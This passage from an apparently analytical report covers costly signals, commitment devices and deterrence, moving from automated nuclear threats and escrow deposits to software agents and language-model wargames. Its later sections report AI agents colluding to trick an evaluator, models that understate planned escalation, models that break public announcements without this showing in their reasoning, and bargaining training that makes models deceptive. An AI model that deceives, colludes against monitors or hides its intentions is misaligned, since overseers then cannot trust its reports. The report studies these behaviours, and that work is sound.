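The MPs became less willing to cross the line even though they did not find the threat more credible, which is harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down, as new information does in the audience-cost experiments. The study did not test either explanation. Fear of accidents does not explain the result, because the MPs put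 the risk of an accident at 26.3 per cent with human control and 28.2 per cent with automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is also uncertain. A fall of nine points among 117 people means that about ten fewer MPs supported crossing the line. Such a difference would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02), but this was one of three outcomes the study compared, and the larger public study with the same wording found no clear effect. Only the first study found that automation made the threat both more credible and more effective.

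### What the participants did not have to work out

In all three studies, participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies also confirmed that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare both threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to future research.

The experiments therefore assume away much of the problem of the hidden off switch, because they measure how people respond to an automated threat after a trusted source has vouched for it. In a real crisis, the agencies might disagree, or might be able to say only that Russia had built such a system, so the effect of automation would probably be smaller.

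Even with this confirmation, the MPs do not seem to have fully accepted the premise. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at only 39 per cent if NATO crosses the line, although an automatic launch system that is switched on should make an attack close to certain unless the system fails or someone intervenes. They may have assumed that Putin could still stop the launch. If so, intelligence that a system is on may not be enough, and a state that wanted to be believed would also have to prove that it could not turn the system off.

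### Letting a rule choose the signal

Sawada and colleagues propose a different use for a machine, one that leaves the defender free to fight or yield. Before the defender knows how much it will value the good, it fixes a rule for which signal it will send at each possible value, and the challenger sees this rule. The defender then learns its value and pays what the rule requires. The challenger sees the payment and decides whether to attack.

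Without such a rule, a high type in the deterrence game has to pay 0.32, because a low type would copy any smaller payment. A low type bound by the rule cannot copy the high type, so the payment only has to be large enough for the challenger to notice. Sawada and colleagues show that the defender should use the smallest positive cost available, which is 0.1 in their illustration.

With a prior of one half, the rule could require high types to pay 0.1 and low types to pay nothing. A high type then expects 1.38 − 0.1 = 1.28 and a low type expects 0, so the defender expects

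0.5 × 1.28 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.64

before it learns its type, compared with 0.53 without a rule.

A defender that does not yet know which type it will be should agree in advance to reveal its type, even though this will expose its weakness if it turns out to be the low type, because the high type gains much more from being recognised than the low type loses.

Even the small payment is needed only because the model has just one free action, doing nothing. If the defender could choose between two free actions, such as publishing one word or another, a binding rule could reveal its type without any payment. The defender could then signal its type by saying "I will fight", which the challenger ignores when nothing binds the defender.

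### When silence shows strength

Since the payment no longer has to discourage imitation, the rule can assign it to either type. The defender should assign it to the rarer one, because then it will have to pay less often. If four out of five defenders are high types, the two possible rules give these average payoffs:

- If high types pay, the defender expects 0.8 × 1.28 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.02.
- If low types pay, the defender expects 0.8 × 1.38 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 1.08.

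The second rule is better. A high type does nothing, and a challenger that sees no payment knows the defender will fight. A low type pays 0.1 to announce that it will yield, and the challenger attacks it. Sawada and colleagues call this the *reversal of meaning*, because spending normally indicates high resolve. The second rule is optimal whenever high types are more common than low types. At a prior of one half, the two rules are equally good.

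The table compares the rules with the other signals in the deterrence game, with the challenger's value between 0 and 2.5.

| Defender's expected payoff | Half are high types | Four in five are high types |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Sunk cost without a rule | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Rule: high types pay 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Rule: low types pay 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| Tied hands, penalty of at most 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
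| Tied hands, penalty of 0.533 or more | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The rule is useful mainly to a defender that cannot create a large penalty for backing down. A defender that can create one still does slightly better by tying its hands.

A rule carries no more risk of war than ordinary sunk costs, because the challenger learns the defender's type either way. This is a considerable advantage when low types would otherwise lock themselves in. If half of all defenders are high types and the challenger's value is at most 1.5, a rule with a cost of 0.1 gives the defender an average payoff of 1.00, and the probability of war is 0.17. Tied hands would raise the average payoff to 1.15, but war would be twice as likely.

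### Who would check the rule

Sawada and colleagues suggest that a law or an automated algorithm could make the rule binding. A legislature could require certain costly actions once the government learned how much a territory was worth to it. An algorithm could assess the government's resolve. It could then either issue warnings that set costly actions in motion or use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone.

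They give several American examples of plans that link conditions to costly actions, including DEFCON, the system of alert levels for American forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the president's advisers that reducing the alert "would be a sign to the Soviet Union". He also wanted to stand down the bomber force as soon as possible, because the alert was using up many spare parts. So the alert was both costly and informative. But McNamara was discussing when to change it, so the government had kept the discretion that a binding rule would take away.

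DEFCON also responds to the level of threat, while the proposed rule has to respond to the defender's resolve. This makes the rule much harder to check. A challenger can read a published law and watch whether the government pays, but it cannot see how much the government values the territory. A government of low resolve could give the responsible agency a false assessment and still comply with the text of the law.

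Publishing an algorithm would not solve this problem. The code would show what the algorithm does with an assessment, but not whether the assessment was honest or whether the government was running the published version. A court or legislative committee with access to secret documents might be able to check both, but the challenger would then have to trust an institution of the state it was thinking of attacking.

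The challenger has good reason to worry, because a low type will regret the rule as soon as it learns its type. If the rule requires high types to pay, a low type can cheat by paying 0.1 and expect 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.22 instead of nothing. Under the reversed rule, it can cheat by not paying and expect 0.32 instead of −0.1. When four in five defenders are high types, the reversal saves the defender only 0.06 on average but raises the low type's gain from cheating from 0.22 to 0.42. It also makes cheating harder to notice, because the low type only has to do nothing. The challenger would discover the cheating only if it attacked a defender that hadn't paid and the defender yielded.

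Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to future research, but in this example the reversed rule can still benefit the defender when some low types cheat. Suppose four in five defenders are high types, half the low types avoid paying, every other defender obeys the rule, and challengers know all this. A challenger that sees no payment should then put the probability of a high type at 8/9. It attacks with probability 0.70 instead of 0.60. The probability of war rises from 0.48 to 0.56, and the defender's average payoff falls from 1.08 to 0.91, which is still more than the 0.85 from ordinary sunk costs. If every low type cheated, challengers would learn nothing from seeing no payment, and the defender's average payoff would fall to 0.81.

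A challenger that misunderstood the reversed rule would be more dangerous. It might assume that payment shows strength and silence shows weakness, as with ordinary sunk costs, and attack every defender that did not pay. These defenders would all be high types, so every attack would lead to war, and the probability of war would be 0.80. Quek's receivers did not respond to sunk costs as senders expected, even when spending had its usual meaning. A defender that wanted its silence to show strength would therefore first have to make sure that the challenger knew and believed the rule.

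## What an AI agent can spend, stake or prove

In the nuclear examples and the signalling rules, a machine acted for a government that had decided what it was willing to fight for. A software agent that bargains for its owner may decide for itself when to threaten and when to give way. The other side then has to judge the program's resolve as well as the owner's.

A costly signal from such an agent is good evidence of resolve only if:

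1. the agent's choices respond to the cost;
2. the receiver can observe the cost, or the arrangement that will impose it;
3. an agent with low resolve would not accept the cost;
4. the agent's aims stay the same until the threat falls due.

Spence and Fearon supply the condition about low resolve, and Schelling and Weeks both point out that the other side has to know about a commitment. Patell and Guest raise the problem of changing aims for governments. This report adds the condition that the agent's choices respond to the cost, which these writers could take for granted because people dislike losing money and leaders dislike losing office. Applying any of the four conditions to software is an extrapolation, since the earlier work is all about people and states.

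The deterrence game can describe a dispute between software agents if one unit of payoff is worth $1,000. Suppose a firm's agent has reserved a week on a computer cluster, and another firm's agent, the challenger, may claim the same week. The week is worth $3,000 to the first firm if it has an urgent job (the high type) and $800 if it doesn't (the low type). If the challenger claims the week, the first agent can give it up or go to arbitration, which costs its firm $1,500 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Arbitration costs the challenger $400, and the week may be worth anything up to $2,500 to it. As before, the challenger claims the week 60 per cent of the time if it expects the first agent to go to arbitration, and always if it expects the agent to give way.

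### Compute, fees and delay

A payment of $320 separates the types in this game if whoever decides whether to pay weighs the money against the week, but a software agent may not do so. Suppose the firm gives its agent $500 to spend on signals and trains it only to keep the week. The agent will pay the $320 whether the week is worth $3,000 or $800 to the firm, because its training doesn't reward it for saving money. The challenger then learns nothing from the payment about what the week is worth to the firm, even though the firm has lost $320.

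If the firm approves each payment itself, the payment is informative again, but about the firm rather than the agent. The challenger can rely on that information only if the firm will also decide whether to go to arbitration.

It is hard to know what an agent would count as a loss. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) refers to reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An agent that offered to shut itself down as a costly signal might not be giving up anything that affects its choices.

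An agent can prove that it has used computing power by solving a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. The solution shows how much computation took place but not how much it cost. A firm with idle machines might do it very cheaply, so the challenger faces the same difficulty as with a rich defender.

Fees are easier to price, but the challenger has to know where the money goes. If the recipient secretly returns part of a fee, even a low type may be willing to pay it.

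Delay is a poor signal for a different reason. The low type may be willing to wait longer than the high type. An agent can work on other tasks while it waits, so delay costs its firm something only if the disputed good loses value in the meantime. Suppose each day of waiting costs the firm a tenth of what the week is worth to it, whether or not it gets the week. A high type loses $300 a day and would wait up to 3.6 days to gain the $1,080 that recognition is worth to it. A low type loses only $80 a day and would wait up to 4 days to gain $320. Any delay long enough to deter the low type would therefore also deter the high type. In Reich's model, too, the parties that wait longest are not the most resolved.

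### A deposit that the firm can lose

Now suppose the firm places a deposit in *escrow*, where an independent third party holds it under agreed conditions. The firm loses the deposit if its agent threatens to go to arbitration and then gives up the week when challenged. Otherwise, the firm gets the deposit back once the week is over.

The deposit is a penalty for backing down, so the smallest one that stops a low type from bluffing is $320 / 0.6, or about $533. A high type always gets the money back and loses only a few weeks' interest.

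The deposit has to be larger if the arrangement is imperfect:

| Circumstances | Smallest deposit that stops a bluff |
|---|---|
| The holder always detects a retreat | $533 |
| The holder detects 80 per cent of retreats | $667 |
| The same deposit backs threats in two disputes | $762 |
| The agent gives its firm's losses half their weight | $1,067 |

No deposit will work if the agent gives no weight to its firm's losses. But a deposit can still be informative if the firm makes the final decision, because the money belongs to the firm.

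Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way for the United States to back a promise of restraint in its use of powerful AI. In their model, both an aggressive and a restrained state make the deposit, and both keep the promise if the deposit is at least as large as what the aggressive state would gain by breaking that promise. Like lock-in, the deposit works by changing what the state will do, without revealing to the rival which kind of state it faces.

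Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow, and each has a counterpart in a dispute between software agents. One is when to return the deposit. If the holder returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to break its promise. They suggest using an asset that the state never needs to take back, such as AI chips in a foreign country. The state could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. The dispute over the computers is simpler, because the threat has no further purpose once the week is over.

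Another difficulty is that a deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive state may be more than any government would agree to risk. In the firms' dispute, the amount at stake is known, and the $533 deposit is less than the week is worth even to the low type.

A powerful state might also take its assets back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time. For a software agent, the equivalent would be breaking into the escrow account, so the deposit is only as reliable as the holder's security.

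### Penalty contracts

A firm could avoid tying up money by signing a contract to pay $533 if its agent backs down. The challenger would have to believe that the firm could pay and that the other party to the contract would collect. Schelling's house seller could get around the buyer's bet by paying the third party to cancel it, and a challenger could try the same with the firm's contract.

A contract that a computer enforces automatically leaves nobody to bribe, but the computer needs a reliable way to detect whether the agent backed down. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea for states, *automatic degradation*, in which a mechanism would lock or destroy a state's important assets if it detected that the state had launched a first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the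 Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

An automatic penalty gives an agent that backs down a reason to hide this from the mechanism, and it may give an opponent a reason to fake a breach. Patell and Guest point out that the larger the penalty, the more anxious the committed party will be to make sure nobody can fake a breach. They are unsure whether such a mechanism should include a way to stop the penalty, because a false alarm could be disastrous without one, but a powerful state might use it to escape punishment.

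### Copies and discarded identities

A firm can run many copies of an agent and point to the same deposit in every dispute. Suppose ten challengers each believe that a $533 deposit backs the threat against them alone. A low type that bluffs in all ten disputes expects to gain 10 × $320 = $3,200 and can lose at most $533. The holder therefore has to tie each deposit to one dispute, or the challengers have to know how many threats it supports.

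An agent can stake its reputation instead of a deposit if others would see it back down and treat it worse afterwards. But the firm can escape this penalty by restarting the agent under a new identity, so the penalty cannot be larger than the cost of replacing the old one.

Suppose an established agent earns $50 more per deal than a new one, and a new agent needs eight deals to catch up. Discarding the identity then costs $400. This is less than the $533 needed to stop every bluff, and at a penalty of 0.4 about 8 per cent of low types bluff in the deterrence game. If the firm has prepared several established identities, the penalty is smaller and more low types will bluff.

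A register that linked every agent to a legally responsible owner would make an identity harder to discard. The reputation would belong to the owner, who would have a reason to restrain all its agents. But the challenger would learn less about any particular agent, since the same owner may run one that follows through on its threats and another that does not.

### When the agent changes before the deadline

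Most signalling models assume that a sender's type is fixed. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the *type-shift problem*. A government's type can change when new people take office or when its existing leaders change their minds, and a rival may expect the government's aims to become more aggressive as it gains power.

In the model, a rival that believes today's government is restrained will still start a preventive war if the government is too likely to become aggressive. It holds back only if that probability is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being attacked later. If the rival would lose 1 from a preventive war and 10 from a later attack, it will accept a chance of at most 10 per cent that the government becomes aggressive.

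A software agent can change much faster than a government. Between a threat and its deadline, the agent's owner may retrain it, replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions without changing its name or record.

Suppose one in five high types turns into a low type after making the threat, because the urgent job falls through or the firm retrains its agent. Challengers that know this put the probability of resistance at 4/5, and they attack about 75 per cent of the time instead of 60. A deposit of $533 would not help, because an agent that had changed would rather forfeit it than lose $1,020 in arbitration.

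With a deposit of $1,020, the changed agent would still go to arbitration, so challengers would attack only 60 per cent of the time. Firms that were low types from the start would not copy the signal, because they would expect to lose $292 by locking themselves in. Firms that start as high types would also benefit from the larger deposit. They would expect about $1,050 on average, counting those that later change, compared with about $770 with the smallest deposit that stops a bluff. But one in five of them would defend a week it no longer needs if a challenger claimed it.

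This solution assumes that retraining changes only how much the agent values the week. If retraining also changes how much the agent values the firm's money, the deposit may lose its effect.

Patell and Guest also describe a *power-shift problem*. A penalty that looks large today may mean little to a state that later becomes far richer and more powerful. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A firm's threat can fail similarly if arbitration becomes so expensive that even a high type would rather forfeit its deposit.

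### Commitments that nobody can see

A binding commitment may be worth nothing to an agent if others cannot see how binding it is. Li (2026) studies this problem for promises in contracts in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*. In one example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower can then repay the loan with interest or default and hand over her own assets. A borrower with more assets has more to lose by defaulting, so she can make a more believable promise.

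When the investor can see the borrower's assets, a borrower with 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50 per cent interest and earn 0.25, while one with 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 per cent and earns 0.16. Li shows that if the investor knows only that the assets may be as low as 0.24, every borrower earns 0.16, however much she has and however unlikely the lowest amount is.

A wealthy borrower cannot prove herself by offering a higher rate, because a poorer one would offer the same rate, attract a larger loan and default. Nor can the two kinds keep offering a rate that only the wealthy one will repay. The wealthy borrower would prefer to offer slightly less. A borrower who planned to default would not, because she would never pay the interest and would only receive a smaller loan. The investor should therefore trust the lower offer, and this breaks up the original arrangement. (Li's result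 relies on a standard rule about how the investor interprets unexpected offers.)

Li concludes that disclosing information about borrowers helps only if it rules out the worst case. Borrowers with the same credit rating, for instance, all get the terms that suit the weakest of them. By the same reasoning, when the stakes behind promises are hidden, an AI agent on a public register might be trusted only as far as the smallest deposit the register accepts. In the deterrence game, a high type can avoid this problem by making its deposit visible.

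Even a visible commitment can fail if others see it imperfectly. Li cites Bagwell's 1995 result that when one player moves first and another responds, slight noise in what the second player sees can destroy the value of moving first. If the second player is already sure what the first has done, it will treat any surprising observation as an error, so the first player gains nothing by doing something different. The deterrence game is less fragile because some defenders make a deposit and others do not, so a challenger that sees deposits imperfectly still learns something from them.

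### Programs that read each other

An agent could also show the other side its source code. If the code contains only an instruction to go to arbitration, publishing it has the same effect as burning a bridge. Code can also commit the agent to an action that depends on what it finds in the other agent's code.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who each decide whether to let others use their disk space. Both do better if both allow it than if both refuse, but each does best by refusing while the other allows it. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, so if they choose only once, both should refuse. Tennenholtz instead has each programmer submit a program to a shared computer, where the programs can read each other. Both can submit a program that allows access if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Neither programmer gains by switching to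 a different program, because the other's program would then refuse, so this pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*.

The same method can prevent the war that may occur when both sides tie their hands. In the $100 dispute where each party could commit to demanding $60, they went to war a quarter of the time and each had an expected payoff of $45. Suppose each party instead submits a program that makes no commitment if the other program is identical and commits to $60 otherwise. Neither program then makes a commitment, and each party gets $50. A party that submits a different program faces an opponent committed to $60, so it gets at most $40.

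However, Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. That amount is $40 here, so another pair of identical programs could give A $60 and B $40. If A submits the program that favours A and B submits the one that splits the money equally, the programs will not match, so both will commit to $60 and the parties will go to war. The parties therefore still have to choose an agreement, even though reading each other's code lets them keep it.

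Exact matching is also fragile, since a single extra space in one program would prevent cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces it with simulation. Its program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulated copy cooperates unconditionally, and each program in the chain then copies that cooperation. In the $100 dispute, suppose the program refrains from committing 5 per cent of the time without simulating its opponent. An opponent that always commits gets $60 in those cases and $30 in the rest, for an average of $31.50, well below the $50 from cooperating.

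Programs can also look for proofs about each other's behavior. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use mathematical logic to build agents that cooperate without having identical code. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot find the proofs they need and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each copy must prove that the other will cooperate.

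Such proofs are not available for most current AI agents, which rely on neural networks with very many parameters that developers often keep secret. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study *partial transparency*, in which each program has only a belief about what the other is. For instance, it may know which family of models the other belongs to. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a simulated population. They see this as a possible danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use transparency to collude.

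*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret another agent's code approximately. The interpretation can be wrong, and the other agent may deliberately try to mislead the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found both deceptive and cooperative strategies in programs that language models wrote.

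Even a perfect reading of a program reveals only what that program would do. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to know that the AI systems it has seen are safe and that there are no others. It would also need to know that nobody had altered a system after the inspection, since someone with access to a model's parameters can easily undo some of its training. A firm could show the challenger an agent that never gives up the week and keep a second agent with authority to surrender it.

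### Proving resolve instead of paying for it

Program equilibrium deals with commitment, but the challenger in the deterrence game also lacks information. If the firm can prove that it has an urgent job, perhaps by showing a customer contract, it does not need a fee or a deposit. The challenger will attack 60 per cent of the time, and the firm expects the full $1,380. A low type has no contract to show, and the challenger infers this from its silence, so the probability of arbitration is 0.30, the same as with a working signal.

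Economists call the underlying argument *unravelling*. Consider again a $100 dispute in which fighting is worth $30 to A, and A and B split equally what A believes they gain by avoiding a fight. Suppose B may be one of three equally likely types, to which fighting is worth $45, $25 or $10.

| Value of fighting to B | B's share if it proves its type | B's share if nobody proves anything | B's share if only the toughest type proves its type |
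|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $57.50 | $48.33 | $57.50 |
| $25 | $47.50 | $48.33 | $43.75 |
| $10 | $40 | $48.33 | $43.75 |

If no B proves its type, A treats every B as average. The toughest type can do better by proving its type. A then knows that any silent B is one of the other two types, and offers it less. The middle type now gains by proving its type as well, which leaves only the weakest type silent, so A learns every B's type even though none had to reveal it.

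This argument assumes that A knows B could have proved its type. Suppose only half of the high types in the deterrence game can prove that they have an urgent job. A challenger that meets a silent firm then puts the probability of a high type at 1/3 and attacks 93 per cent of the time. The overall probability of arbitration is 0.38, compared with 0.30 if every high type could prove its type and 0.443 if none could. High types without proof still need a costly signal. They expect $480, compared with $609 if no firm could prove anything.

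Evidence is also less convincing when the sender can choose what to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that commits to a public test but can also run private tests and reveal only some of their results. They find that the sender cannot get the full benefit of its commitment if selective disclosure would be useful to the sender and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run.

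The same problem can arise with tests of AI agents. Suppose an agent with high resolve always passes a test of whether it carries out its threats, while one with low resolve passes 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, a pass in a single public test raises the probability of high resolve from 50 to 83 per cent. But if the firm can run the test ten times in private and publish one result, 89 per cent of low-resolve agents will have a pass to show, and a published pass raises the probability to only 53 per cent.

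### Facts that are dangerous to reveal

Sometimes a party could prove its resolve or strength, but the proof would reveal something its opponent could exploit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. One can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point.

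Suppose the territory is worth $100, war costs each country $10, and the second country wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The first country thinks the two equally likely, so it does best to offer $30, which only a weak country will accept. A strong country expects $60 from fighting, so it refuses. If the strong country admitted the inspectors, the first country would raise its offer to $60, but could then attack the weak point. If that attack cost the strong country $20, it would be left with $40. It therefore keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

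DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The strong country admits the inspectors only if the first country has already committed to making an acceptable offer and not exploiting the weak point. If the first country commits to offering a strong country $65, the strong country gets $5 more than it would expect from war, and the first country gets $35 instead of $20. A weak country would also like to claim the $65, but the inspectors would discover that it is weak.

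Each side's decision now depends on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton handle this with devices that check one another before revealing anything, much as Tennenholtz's programs do. If every device is the expected one, each reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreement. If one party uses a different device, the others punish that party without revealing any information to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible agreement that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it. They also describe a version that uses programs that check what other programs do instead of requiring an exact match. These programs can occasionally be exploited because they sometimes cooperate without checking.

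To prove one fact about itself, an AI agent may have to reveal others. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that sharing source code or neural network parameters could expose information that an opponent can use. For example, the firm's agent might prove that it will go to arbitration but also reveal the lowest price at which it would sell the week. The ability to prove things can even be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases in which the receiver would use full information to take all the gains, and finds that in some equilibria the sender is worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

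*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the published version of the work, discusses what it would take to build these devices. An agent would have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. It might also have to separate the code for its strategy from its private information, so that it could share one without the other. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

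Developers would have to coordinate before agents could rely on reading each other's code, since agents trained separately may not be able to understand each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities their framework requires. With a deposit, the challenger does not have to read the agent's code, only to trust the escrow holder and know that the agent or its firm would mind losing the money. The firm can also keep its lowest price private while showing that it is prepared to go to arbitration.

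## Whether language models send and recognise costly signals

Many software agents now run on *large language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Researchers have had these models play games that involve threats, promises and bargaining. Most experiments let the models send messages for free, and a few add deposits or contracts.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

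On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then publicly announced the action it intended to take, called its *signal*, and chose the action it would really take, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numbers that Payne used for scoring. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action had been replaced knew that this was an accident.

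Signals matched actions about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 kept their word in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in 50 per cent. Claude's reliability fell sharply as the crisis grew more serious:

| Level of escalation | Claude did what it signalled | Claude did less | Claude did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

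At the higher levels, Claude understated what it was about to do and hardly ever bluffed. Payne thinks Claude was building trust at low stakes to exploit it later. Understatement may help a player take territory by surprise, but it is a poor way to deter a rival, because the rival will expect less resistance than it will meet.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Models did sometimes reduce the level of violence, but the mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. This makes it hard to study signals of resolve in these games, because there is little for a signal to reveal if no player ever yields.

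Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. He counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could observe the response, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. The figure was 18 per cent for actions that involved using tactical nuclear weapons or something worse. To be sure of his conclusion, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. Models may also have turned to nuclear weapons mainly when their rival was already unlikely to back down. The same selection problem affects studies of real crises.

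### Cheap talk with a reputation

Payne's models gave up nothing by announcing an intention, so the announcement was not a sunk-cost signal. It did not tie their hands either, because the rules did not penalise a model that then did something else. The signals were cheap talk between players that would meet again on the next turn, and a model that did not do what it had announced risked only its reputation.

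The models kept track of reputations. Opponents rated the recent signals of Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible about half the time, but Gemini's only 21 per cent of the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a major escalation on turn 18 but took a much milder action. On turn 19, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had noted the earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and its actions, and it forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign, and an accident then turned it into all-out nuclear war.

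Both models chose their actions at the same time, so a rival apparently saw a signal only after choosing its own action for that turn. Even a trusted signal therefore came too late to deter that action, though it could add to the sender's record. In the deterrence game, by contrast, the challenger always sees the signal before deciding.

Payne also found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's. This shows that the models know Schelling's ideas, but the game did not test whether they can apply them, because it gave them no way to bind themselves.

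Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. A game between two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could have many causes.

The political scientists Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about war. They argue that wargames are meant for studying human judgement, while a game between language models provides data on language models. They are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends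 on it. If a model is trained on this material, its training data will contain much less about how to retreat or accept defeat.

This is a good reason not to predict the behaviour of states from Payne's results. It matters less for studying how artificial agents treat each other's signals, since the models are then the subject of the study. Even so, a model playing a head of state may behave differently from one bargaining over a delivery date. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, so its behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Developers have also released newer models since Payne's tournament, which may play differently.

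### What free messages change

Several other experiments examine cheap talk in simpler games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. A model did best by attacking alone and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing, but both did better under peace than in a mutual attack. Without messages, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in war. When the models could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent.

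Chupilkin explains the fall in wars by signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests another cause. The models could read each other's messages only after the first period, and his averages imply that at least 51 of the 52 wars without messages, and at least 33 of the 34 with them, began in that period. Most of the difference therefore arose before either model had read anything from the other, so information in the messages cannot have caused it. The prospect of exchanging messages, or writing down a peaceful intention of their own, may have made the models more restrained.

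*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) avoids this difficulty by showing each player the other's message before either acts. The researchers tested four small models whose internal workings researchers can examine: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony, in which the players' interests agree. Each game was described in six ways, such as a business matter or international relations. The researchers ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and description, with and without messages, or 19,200 pairs in total.

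The agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages made 71 of the 96 combinations clearly more stable and five clearly less stable. The agents also earned more on average when they could send messages.

Agents that switch actions less often are easier to predict, but this does not mean that they told the truth or believed each other. Lorè and his co-authors measured only whether an agent repeated its previous action. Much of the drop in switching comes from Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90 per cent of the time when they could not talk. A player that chose at random each round would switch at most half the time. The two models even alternated in Harmony, where one action is better whatever the other player does. For Gemma and Falcon, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Talk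 seems to have made play much less erratic, but its effect on trust is unclear.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their word. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public announcement of what each player would do in a one-off game, then let each model choose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

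The researchers assigned these announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make. In a game played only once, the result is also roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts. More surprisingly, when models departed from their announcements, their written reasoning usually showed no sign that they were breaking a promise. Reading an agent's reasoning may therefore fail to reveal a bluff.

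Training can make the problem worse. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargained over prices while each knew something the other did not. Training that rewarded better deals made them deceptive under several set-ups. Firms will want to train their agents to get good deals, so they may end up with agents whose claims others have reason to ignore.

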